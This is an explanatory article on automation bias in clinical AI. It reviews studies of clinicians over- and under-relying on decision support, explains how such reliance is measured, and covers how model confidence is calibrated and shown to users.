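# Designing clinical AI to prevent automation bias before deployment

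## What is automation bias, and what can developers do about it before deployment?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts that output. In medicine, it arises with clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians patient-specific predictions, alerts or recommendations. This software increasingly runs on machine-learning models. It usually helps, but it is sometimes wrong, and a clinician who accepts a wrong output without enough checking repeats the error.

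Computer-read electrocardiograms (ECGs) are an old example of automation bias. Many ECG machines print a suggested diagnosis beside the tracing, and they sometimes wrongly report atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023), a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, describes a study of these errors. Although clinicians could read the tracing themselves, they accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received rhythm drugs and blood thinners for a condition they did not have.

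### The errors and their names

Accepting the false atrial fibrillation is a commission error, a mistake made by following wrong automated advice. People can make this error even when contrary evidence is in plain view. *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, in the patient-safety magazine PSQH, describes a nurse who went to an automated dispensing cabinet for Dilantin, an epilepsy drug. The screen showed diltiazem, a heart drug that lowers blood pressure. The nurse noticed that the screen and the patient's medication record disagreed, but followed the screen. By the next morning the patient had dangerously low blood pressure and a slow pulse.

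A doctor makes an omission error by missing something because the system did not flag it. Schwartz and colleagues expect language models to cause both omission and commission errors. When they asked GPT-3.5, a since-superseded OpenAI model, for a plan to treat a patient with HIV and a fungal meningitis, the plan included starting HIV drugs early, which a randomised trial had found to raise mortality. A doctor who followed it would make a commission error. If a model's plan for a fungal bloodstream infection leaves out removing an infected catheter, and the doctor does not think of it either, the doctor makes an omission error.

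Researchers cannot observe the bias directly, so they measure behaviour. Over-reliance is accepting wrong AI advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Under-reliance is also common. Wong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, note that clinicians override many medication warnings because the warnings are so frequent and mean so little. Appropriate reliance is following the AI's correct advice and overruling its wrong advice. This definition matters for design because a developer can reduce over-reliance by making clinicians distrust all of the system's advice, which is no improvement if they then reject correct advice too.

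### From the cockpit to the clinic

The concept comes from aviation. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied how people use automated aids in flight, described it in a 1996 chapter as using automation as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Goddard's 2012 doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, credits the term to a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which students flew a laboratory simulation with or without an automated aid. When the aid was unreliable, students who had it made more errors than those without it, even though the experimenters had told them it was not perfect.

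Medical researchers took up the question later. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) is a systematic review covering several fields with a focus on healthcare, and the thesis describes its findings in detail. Goddard pooled four healthcare studies in which some clinicians received wrong computer advice and others received none. Three studies involved ECGs, and one involved nurses checking drug infusion orders. Participants given wrong advice made 231 wrong decisions out of 427, compared with 172 out of 407 for those given none. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), so wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter.

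Clinicians with no advice still made the error 42% of the time, so agreement with wrong advice doesn't prove that the advice caused the error. A clearer sign is a negative consultation, in which a clinician changes a correct judgement to a wrong one after receiving wrong advice. These made up between 6% and 11% of cases in four studies that recorded answers before and after the advice. One of them, by Friedman and colleagues in 1999, tested two diagnostic programs called QMR and Iliad. The programs led doctors to add the correct diagnosis to their list in 12% of cases and to drop it in 6%. An evaluation that reports only average accuracy would show the net improvement but not how often doctors dropped a correct diagnosis.

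### Why clinicians stop checking

The simplest proposed cause is that checking takes time and thought. Schwartz and colleagues argue that people naturally choose what takes the least mental effort, which often means accepting the output without question. The PSQH article suggests that once a machine does a task, people feel less need to watch over it.

Trust is the most researched cause of automation bias. Goddard treats reliance as a trade-off between trust in the system and confidence in one's own judgement, and cites a 2005 study in which physicians accepted a program's advice more readily when they were unsure of their own diagnosis. In Goddard's own experiment, 26 British general practitioners wrote prescriptions for 20 written cases, then saw simulated advice that was right 70% of the time and could change their answers. Their trust in that particular system influenced how often they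 switched, but their trust in decision support generally had no significant association with switching. With so few participants this is weak evidence, but it is encouraging because developers can influence how much people trust a product and can do very little about their attitudes to computers. Fluent, assured text from language models may increase trust further. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern but found no study that had tested it directly.

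Workload is a third candidate. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. Many researchers call this lapse "complacency" and consider it closely related to automation bias. But the evidence is mixed. Goddard cites one study in which harder trials made participants inspect the data more closely.

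The last cause is diffused responsibility. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* raises the possibility that clinicians transfer responsibility to the machine, an effect reportedly strongest when the machine classifies a case as normal. Flight simulations give this some support. In one, reported in *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, making people responsible for overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias. In another, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

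Interface design has the most influence over the effort of checking a prediction and the clinician's trust in it. It can change how many clicks it takes to reach the evidence and how certain a prediction looks. It has much less influence over how many patients are waiting or whom the hospital will blame, which are matters for the people who run the ward. Goddard's review found tentative evidence about which features matter. Clinicians were more likely to change their answer to match wrong advice when the display made the advice prominent, and too much detail made people less cautious. Advice given as a command ("give drug X") seemed riskier than a display of the patient's or system's status, because a command lets the user skip a step of reasoning. Each finding rests on about one study, so they are better treated as hypotheses to test than as rules.

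### Why a more accurate model is not enough

Developers should make the model as accurate as they can, but a more accurate model also makes people less likely to catch the errors that remain. After a long run of correct outputs, checking seems like wasted work, so people do less of it. The total number of errors still falls, but the next one is more likely to go unnoticed.

Improving a model's accuracy prevents less harm if clinicians come to trust the model and catch a smaller share of its errors. If a model is wrong in a share *e* of cases and clinicians catch a share *d* of those errors, an error gets through in a share *e* × (1 − *d*) of cases. For example, if a hypothetical model is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and clinicians catch 6 of the errors, 4 reach patients. If developers then reduce the errors to 4 in 100 cases, but clinicians trust the model more and catch only 1, 3 still reach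 patients. The model makes 60% fewer errors, but the number that reach patients falls by only 25%.

It is unclear whether *d* falls this much in clinics. Goddard's review found several studies in which monitoring got worse when automation was highly but not perfectly reliable, and some in which a less reliable aid produced better performance because people stayed alert. Most of that work used aviation-style monitoring tasks, in which an operator watches gauges for a rare fault, which differs from a doctor reading one patient's results at a time. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* nonetheless applies this point to medicine, stating that people are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, when they are handling several tasks, and when they are at the end of a shift.

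The errors that remain may also be harder to notice. Goddard describes a 2001 study of computer-aided detection that found no automation bias, mostly because the computer's false alarms looked different from human mistakes and observers could easily dismiss them. Better training would presumably remove such crude errors first and leave the plausible ones, such as a confident prediction of low cancer risk for a patient unlike any in the training data.

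### An experiment with prescribing alerts

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested how wrong decision support affects prescribing. In the study, 120 students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees each prescribed for nine written patient cases on a simulated system. Every patient's drug list included one drug that would seriously endanger that patient. The system gave no alerts for three patients and correctly flagged the dangerous drug for another three. For the other three, it failed to flag the dangerous drug and raised a false alarm over a safe one. The researchers scripted the alerts, so no predictive model was involved. They told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check them against a drug reference built into the system.

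| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which the student missed the dangerous drug (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Scenarios in which the student left out the safe drug (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |
| All prescribing errors | 320 | 132 | 597 |

Correct alerts helped the students greatly. With wrong alerts, they did much worse than with none, because some students missed a dangerous drug they would have caught unaided. The 8.3% in the middle column reflects under-reliance, where students saw a correct warning and overrode it. Neither interruptions nor more complicated patients changed the size of the bias, which casts doubt on the idea that workload is the main cause.

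*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) used logs from the same experiment to see which students had checked the alerts. In scenarios where students opened the drug reference, they spent 34% of their time on it when there were no alerts, 26.6% when the alerts were wrong and 18.2% when the alerts were correct. Students who made errors spent less of their time on it than students who did not. This fits the effort explanation well. So does an earlier analysis of the same students, which found that those who made omission errors were under lower mental load than the others. They were not overwhelmed and seem to have been making little effort.

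Even among students who opened the page that contradicted a false alarm, 45.9% followed the alarm. Human-factors researchers call this "looking but not seeing". It is a problem for any design whose only safeguard is a link to the evidence or a line of small print asking the user to verify. Lyell and colleagues add that, by 2017, training people about the bias, exposing them to failures and prompting them to verify had done little to reduce it.

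The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the exact percentages, which should not be generalized far beyond this study. Like most experiments in this field, it was a vignette study, in which participants judged written cases instead of live patients. The participants were students, most of whom had little experience with prescribing software, and their mistakes could not harm a patient. The alerts were wrong in half of the scenarios that had them, a rate that no hospital would knowingly accept.

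### Where reliance enters the design

A hypothetical system uses a chest X-ray, vital signs and blood tests to estimate how likely an emergency department patient is to have pneumonia. At each stage of development, its developers make a decision, knowingly or not, that will affect how doctors rely on it.

- When they choose the training objective, they decide whether the model should only pick the right label as often as possible or should also be calibrated, so that of the patients to whom it gives 80%, about 80% have pneumonia.
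- When they choose the output format, they decide whether the doctor sees the word "pneumonia", a percentage, or, in cases where the model is likely to be wrong, no prediction at all (a design known as selective prediction).
- When they write the explanation, they decide whether the prediction comes with a highlighted patch of the X-ray, a list of the findings that drove it, a paragraph of prose or nothing.
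- When they fit the system into the workflow, they decide whether the prediction is waiting when the doctor opens the chart or appears only after the doctor has recorded a diagnosis, which is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes users think for themselves.
- When they plan user testing, they decide whether to measure the model's accuracy alone or also to put seeded errors, wrong outputs placed there on purpose, in front of doctors and count how many they catch.

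## How is over-reliance measured, and how common is it among clinicians?

To count negative consultations, researchers need to know what a clinician thought before seeing the AI's advice, so most experiments record the clinician's judgement of a case both before and after the advice appears. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI advice, and 20 of them used this design. Only two of the 22 recruited people with relevant expertise, so the measures are better established than the rates of over-reliance among clinicians.

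### Comparing judgements before and after the advice

Suppose clinicians make 300 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has pneumonia, with an AI that is right on 240 and wrong on 60. The decisions fall into four groups, depending on whether the clinician's initial answer was right and whether the AI's was.

| First judgement | AI's advice | Decisions | Right at the end | Wrong at the end |
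|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| All | | 300 | 240 | 60 |

The clinicians were right on 200 decisions before the advice and 240 after it, so their accuracy rose from 67% to 80%. The net gain of 40 came from 50 useful corrections minus 10 negative consultations. But when the advice was wrong, the clinicians abandoned a quarter of the judgements they had initially got right (10 of 40), and the rise in overall accuracy doesn't show this.

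Raees and Papangelis describe two measures, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, that measure the gain and the loss separately. "Relative AI reliance" is the share of people who switched to the right answer when they were first wrong and the AI was right, which here is 50 of 80, or 62.5%. "Relative self-reliance" is the share who kept their right answer when the AI was wrong, which here is 30 of 40, or 75%. The remaining 25% are the negative consultations. If a new design only makes people trust the AI less, the first measure falls as the second rises.

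In this example, the AI alone would also have been right on 240 of the 300 decisions, so adding clinicians did not improve accuracy. In 280 cases, the clinician's initial answer or the AI's advice was correct; in the other 20, both were wrong. Clinicians still got 40 of those 280 wrong, 10 because they followed wrong advice and 30 because they rejected correct advice. With an AI this accurate, under-reliance caused three times as many of these errors as over-reliance, although this count does not reflect differences in harm between mistakes.

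Many experiments report cruder measures. Of the 22 in the review, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched after seeing its advice. Agreement and switching rates don't reflect whether the advice was right. In the example, a clinician who copied every output would score 100% on agreement and 80% on accuracy, the same accuracy as the clinicians who thought about each case. Most of the experiments also used questionnaires about trust, confidence or similar impressions, but as Raees and Papangelis point out, people can report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

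### How the denominator changes the rate

Those 10 lost judgements can look rare or common, depending on what a researcher divides them by.

| What the researcher counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 negative consultations | All 300 decisions | 3.3% |
| 10 negative consultations | The 60 decisions with wrong advice | 16.7% |
| 10 negative consultations | The 40 correct first judgements that met wrong advice | 25% |
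| 30 final answers that matched wrong advice | The 60 decisions with wrong advice | 50% |

Clinicians abandoned a correct first judgement after wrong advice from the AI in 3.3% of all decisions. That rate depends heavily on how many AI errors the experimenters included. If the AI were wrong on 150 of the 300 decisions and the clinicians behaved as before, they would receive wrong advice after 100 correct first judgements and abandon 25 of them. The rate across all decisions would rise to 8.3%, while the rate among correct first judgements followed by wrong advice would stay at 25%.

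The 25% figure is therefore more useful for comparing two versions of an interface. To estimate harm in a hospital, a developer can apply it to the error rate expected there. If the AI were wrong on 5% of 300 decisions, clinicians would get wrong advice on 15. They would have been right on 10 of those without the AI, and the advice would lead them to get two or three of the 10 wrong, or 0.8% of all decisions. This estimate is probably too low, because people tend to check less when errors are rare.

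The 50% in the last row includes the 20 decisions that the clinicians had already gotten wrong before seeing the advice. Raees and Papangelis call this the traditional way of counting over-reliance, and about half of the experiments they reviewed used it. Newer studies leave such cases out because the advice did not change the answer. Two papers could therefore report over-reliance of 50% and 25% for clinicians who behaved identically.

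### Recording only the final answer

In some experiments, clinicians see the advice together with the case and give one answer. This resembles a ward where the prediction is already on screen when the doctor opens the chart. In the example, researchers using this design would see that 30 of the 60 answers given after wrong advice were wrong, but they could not separate the 10 errors that the advice caused from the 20 that would have happened anyway.

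A comparison group solves part of the problem, but it shows only the net effect of wrong advice. Similar clinicians judging the same 60 cases without AI would get about 40 right, compared with 30 for those who saw wrong advice, a net loss of 10. That could mean the advice misled clinicians in 10 cases and helped in none, or that it misled them in 15 and prompted a closer look that fixed 5 others.

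In the before-and-after design, asking for a first judgement may change how people treat the advice that follows. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. A test that always collects a first judgement may therefore find less over-reliance than the same product would cause on a ward where clinicians see the prediction first. People also change their minds for no particular reason, especially on borderline cases, so a study needs a group that answers twice without advice to measure how often this happens.

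### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used the before-and-after design with 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Pathologists do this routinely before genetic testing, because a sample with too little tumour DNA can give a false negative. The experts judged 20 images without AI, then the same images two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen.

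The researchers used a working cell-detection model instead of scripted advice. They had trained it on one of the three image collections in the study, so it made the kind of mistakes models make on unfamiliar data. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for one type of DNA sequencing.

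The experts made 560 judgements with the AI. In 67 of them, they moved their estimate across the 25% threshold to agree with it. Of these switches, 29 were useful corrections and 38 were negative consultations. Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 negative consultations as a 7% rate of automation bias, close to the 6% to 11% in the older studies that Goddard reviewed. This rate is a share of all 560 judgements, including those where the AI was right and could not have caused a negative consultation. The rate must have been higher among correct first judgements that were followed by wrong advice.

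By this measure the switches did slightly more harm than good, yet the experts' estimates improved on average. Without time pressure, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 when they had the AI. If the true figure is 30%, for example, a pathologist who moves from 45% to 24% gets closer to the truth but ends up on the wrong side of the cutoff that determines whether the sample is fit for the test. A developer who reported only the average error would miss these mistakes, which matter most.

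For half of the images, the experts had to answer within a 10-second countdown. Negative consultations were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 judgements each. The errors in these cases were larger under time pressure, missing the true percentage by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without the countdown. This difference is only suggestive because there were just 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely.

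There is firmer evidence that the experts leaned on the AI more when they were hurried. When answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has moved halfway toward the AI's estimate, which corresponds to a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it fully. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of this measure that always stays between 0 and 1. Its average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017).

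A weight near 0.5 means roughly averaging the expert's estimate with the AI's, which is sensible if the two are independent and equally good. But it should worry developers that the experts also moved towards the AI's estimates when these were poor, although they moved less. Rosbach and colleagues call this an anchoring effect, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen.

The study has two main weaknesses. No group judged the images twice without AI, so ordinary variation over two weeks could explain some of the 67 switches. The countdown also does not fully reproduce the pressure in a busy laboratory, which the researchers note comes from the number of cases waiting.

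### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports much higher figures. In the study, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which served as a training set, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

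| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Part of the large gap between this result and the pathologists' 7% arises because the mammography percentages cover only the images with wrong suggestions. Across all 40 images, wrong ratings after wrong suggestions made up about 24% of readings by the inexperienced group and 16% by the very experienced group. Those figures include ratings that the radiologists would have got wrong without help. The experiment recorded only one answer per image and included no unaided readings, so it can't be used to calculate a rate of negative consultations.

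The set-up may also have affected the result, because the first ten suggestions were all correct and gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. But 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, which should have made them suspicious, and they still followed many of the wrong ones. The gap of 60 percentage points among the inexperienced readers is too large for a few difficult images to explain.

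Estimates of how common over-reliance is vary between studies. In experiments that recorded judgements before and after the advice, clinicians switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in roughly 6% to 11% of all cases. In the mammography experiment, which showed the suggestion from the start, clinicians were wrong in between half and four-fifths of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. In the study of misread ECGs, clinicians accepted a quarter of the false diagnoses. That study is closer to everyday practice, but it involved a much older kind of software.

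### A trial with ChatGPT

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how doctors are affected by wrong advice from a language model, which gives its advice in prose and usually includes reasons. From June to August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Alongside their usual references, they could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases.

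The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), sets out the scoring. Physicians earned points for listing plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed each one, for their top diagnosis and for sensible next steps. Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint). For the top diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

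These averages understate the gap between the groups on the cases with errors, because the flawed-advice group also had three cases with sound advice. If those physicians did as well on the sound cases as the other group did, they averaged about 62% on the flawed ones, 23 points below the other group. Consulting the AI was also optional, and only about 70% of participants in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

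Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected in NEJM AI in 2026 that wrong information from any source would lower doctors' scores. In their view, the trial shows that misinformation misleads people, which nobody doubted, but not whether doctors defer to a machine more than they would to anyone else. The trial's registration supports their criticism of the design, since both groups received AI advice and neither received the same errors from another source.

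A third group would show whether physicians defer more to a machine than to a human colleague. Its members would read identical recommendations, errors included, but would believe that a colleague had written them. If their scores fell as far as those of the ChatGPT group, the errors themselves would explain the result. If their scores fell less, the difference would measure the extra deference physicians give to a machine. That difference would probably be smaller than the 14 points in the original trial, so the study would need many more physicians. The original trial planned for 25 in each group, enough to detect a gap of about 8 points.

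The trial also had no group without advice, so it can't show how much worse flawed advice is than none. This limitation matters more to a developer. Physicians in the comparison group received correct advice, which presumably raised their scores. The 14-point difference therefore reflects both the harm from flawed advice, which misled some physicians, and the lack of the help that the comparison group received.

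The Zwaan objection is sound as a point about causes, but a patient who receives the wrong treatment is no better off if the doctor would have believed a colleague too. The cause could still change what a developer builds. If doctors defer to machines in particular, reminding them that the advice comes from a fallible AI might help. If they believe any plausible text, a reminder would do little, and developers would do better to make the claims easier to check. *Augmentation or erosion?*, which appraised the trial alongside other evidence of harm from AI reliance, concludes that this evidence comes from single studies or studies with design limitations, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

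### Does experience protect clinicians?

Experienced clinicians are less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions, at least when reading images. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as inexperienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern among nine readers of brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without AI but only 23.3% with it. The rate fell from 60% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and did not change for very experienced ones. Each group contributed only 30 such readings, so the percentages are uncertain.

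Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, compared 20 radiology residents at two stages of training. The residents read 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. GPT-4 Turbo had drafted the cases and two radiologists had checked them. Each case had two versions, one with a reasonable estimate and one with a misleading estimate, and each resident saw only one version, so the misleading estimates were not confined to the harder cases.

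Residents in their first three years chose the right management in 77.3% of cases with a reasonable estimate and 45.3% with a misleading one. For cancers, their figure fell from 92% to 48%. The figure for residents in their fourth and fifth years barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. These senior residents had all completed a rotation in breast radiology, so the study can't separate the effect of general experience from that of practice in the specialty.

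Part of this protection may come from experienced clinicians paying less attention to the AI, whether it is right or wrong. In the pathology experiment, each step up a four-step scale of experience was associated with a 0.06 drop in the reliance score, or about 0.18 between the least and the most experienced. Following either good or bad advice raises the score, so a lower score doesn't show that senior pathologists were better at telling the two apart. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), a summary of a scoping review of 45 studies, reports that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI than less experienced ones, although the results were inconsistent.

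The people who could benefit most from AI may also be the most easily misled by it. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked diagnoses before and after using an AI. Accuracy improved for 65 students, mostly those who had started out weakest, and worsened for 26. Both groups gave the AI higher influence ratings than students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they seem to have noticed that it changed their minds without knowing whether their answers had improved.

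Clinicians' confidence is also an unreliable measure of over-reliance. Pathologists who were more confident when working alone relied slightly less on the AI. But using the AI raised pathologists' average confidence from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale, and those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. Asking clinicians within a product whether they are sure would therefore produce more reassuring answers simply because they were using the AI.

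Some clinicians may be at more risk of under-reliance because of their experience with earlier software. A senior radiologist who advised on *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study in mammography, said that many colleagues had had bad experiences with older computer-aided detection and might distrust AI as a result.

Much less is known about how over-reliance varies by professional role. The pathology experiment included 25 pathologists but only two residents and one non-physician, too few to compare the groups. In the research that Columbia University describes, both physicians and laypeople deferred more to the AI when its recommendation came first. Rates from separate studies of nurses, students and specialists are hard to compare because the tasks, error rates and denominators differ.

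### Does training protect them?

The 20-hour AI course in Qazi and colleagues' trial did not prevent physicians from following wrong advice. The trial could not show whether the course reduced the problem, because every participant had taken it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a randomised trial of 60 doctors, also recruited only people with AI training. To measure a course's effect, researchers would have to assign some physicians to take it and others to go without, then give both groups the same seeded errors and the same correct advice. Including correct advice would let them check for under-reliance as well.

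Training may still help, but a developer can't count on it to make a product safe. Lyell and colleagues had already found by 2017 that it did little to reduce the bias. Nor can a developer count on experience, because junior doctors also use the software, often with no senior colleague nearby. A hospital also has to train each new arrival, whereas a change to the interface reaches every user each time they open the program.

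Some of the remedies researchers propose are therefore changes to the product. In *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, a Radiological Society of North America article about the mammography experiment, Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Jabbour and colleagues later tested explanations in a 2023 trial, and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a behavioural nudge in 2026 with 72 physicians who already had AI training.

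## Does showing the model's confidence help clinicians catch its errors?

Developers often show a model's confidence so that clinicians can tell which predictions to check more carefully. A doctor can move on quickly after seeing "pneumonia, 95%" but knows to look at the X-ray again after seeing "pneumonia, 60%". Showing confidence reduces over-reliance only if scores tend to be lower when the model is wrong, and if doctors respond to a low score by checking the case instead of just rejecting the advice. Developers have good methods for correcting the scores, but experiments on how people respond to the scores have been less encouraging.

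### Measuring calibration

Developers usually check calibration with a reliability diagram. They run the model on patients whose diagnosis they know and group the patients by score. For each group, they plot the average score on the horizontal axis and the share of patients who had the disease on the vertical axis. If the model is perfectly calibrated, all the points lie on the diagonal.

The table below gives the numbers behind such a diagram for a hypothetical pneumonia model. It covers 1,000 emergency patients, 300 of whom have pneumonia. The model produces only three scores, which keeps the arithmetic short.

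| Model's score | Patients | Patients with pneumonia | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 840 | 210 | 25% | 15 points |
| 50% | 120 | 60 | 50% | 0 points |
| 90% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 15 points |

This model is overconfident in both directions. Its high scores are too high and its low scores are too low.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the size of each group:

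ECE = Σ (patients in group ÷ all patients) × |observed share − average score|

The expected calibration error (ECE) here is 0.84 × 15 + 0.12 × 0 + 0.04 × 15, or 13.2 percentage points. Patients with low scores account for 12.6 of those points because they make up 84% of the group. The patients scored at 90% add only 0.6 points, although doctors are probably least likely to question those predictions. A developer who looks only at the ECE could miss a serious problem in a small group.

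A low ECE also doesn't show that a model is useful. If a model gave all 1,000 patients a score of 30%, its ECE would be zero, because 30% of them have pneumonia. But the score would not help a doctor tell which patients have pneumonia or which predictions to check.

### Correcting an overconfident model

Neural networks and language models are particularly prone to overconfidence, as Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, note. A simple and common correction is temperature scaling. Before a model produces a probability, it computes a raw score *z*, which is the logarithm of the odds. Temperature scaling divides this raw score by a constant *T*, the temperature:

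probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z/T))

A temperature above 1 moves every probability closer to 50%. The developer chooses the temperature that makes the probabilities best fit the known diagnoses of patients the model did not train on. When there are several possible diagnoses, the developer divides each raw score by the same temperature before converting the scores to probabilities.

In the example, a temperature of 2 makes all three scores match the observed shares, so the ECE falls to zero. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The temperature halves the logarithm of the odds, which is the same as taking their square root, so the odds become 3 to 1, or 75%. The same calculation turns 10% into 25% and leaves 50% unchanged.

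Temperature scaling rarely corrects a real model completely, because one constant cannot fix both overconfidence about some patients and underconfidence about others. It also doesn't change the order of the patients or which diagnosis is most likely, so the model makes the same mistakes, although its confidence scores are more realistic.

### Why calibration fails in a new hospital

Suppose the corrected model moves to a clinic where only 5% of patients have pneumonia, instead of 30%. A score of 80% no longer means an 80% chance of pneumonia. The new chance is easiest to calculate using odds, the chance that a patient has the disease divided by the chance that they don't.

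- A score of 80% is odds of 4 (0.8 ÷ 0.2).
- Before the model sees any data, a patient's odds of pneumonia are 0.429 at the old hospital (0.3 ÷ 0.7) and 0.053 at the new clinic (0.05 ÷ 0.95).
- The odds at the clinic are therefore 0.123 times the odds at the hospital.
- Multiplying 4 by 0.123 gives odds of 0.49, which is a probability of about 33%.

A doctor at the clinic who takes the score at face value expects four in five of these patients to have pneumonia, when only one in three does. The X-ray evidence is just as strong as before, but the score is too high because it still reflects how common pneumonia was at the old hospital.

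If the developer knows the new prevalence, they only need to multiply every patient's odds by 0.123 to correct the scores. Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it pulls scores towards 50% but never past it, and here a score of 80% has to fall to 33%.

The calculation assumes that only the prevalence has changed, so that the model's scores for patients with pneumonia follow the same pattern in both places, as do its scores for patients without it. This is often untrue, because the clinic may have a different X-ray machine or see patients at an earlier stage of illness. In that case no simple formula will recover the right probabilities, and the developer has to check calibration again on local patients.

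### Can people learn to correct the score themselves?

A doctor who works with an overconfident system for long enough might learn to discount its confidence. Li and Steyvers tested whether people can do this with 200 participants recruited online. In each of 50 rounds, a participant watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw which colour an AI had picked as more common and how confident it was. The participant judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The two colours were equally common, so the confidence score was the only useful information.

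The AI was simulated and was right half the time. The researchers varied how its confidence related to its accuracy.

| AI's confidence | Judged correctly, rounds 1–10 | Judged correctly, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People who saw the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at the start. By the end they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones, so they had not become suspicious of everything. The reversed scores were much harder, and 44% of the people who saw them never learned to use them well.

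To explain the learning, Li and Steyvers fitted a formula for how people translate stated confidence into belief:

log-odds of believed accuracy = *b* + *w* × log-odds of stated confidence

Developers make the same two kinds of adjustment. Changing *b* shifts all the scores up or down, like the prevalence correction, and changing *w* stretches or compresses them, like temperature scaling. Participants began with too much trust, believing that an AI reporting 50% confidence was right about 65% of the time. With the overconfident AI, *b* fell from 0.62 to −1.9.

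This result does not justify releasing a badly calibrated model. Participants received feedback within seconds of every judgement, while a doctor may learn the true diagnosis days later or never. The researchers also made the scores unusually informative, so that an ideal observer could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. Participants also had no view of their own to defend or fall back on.

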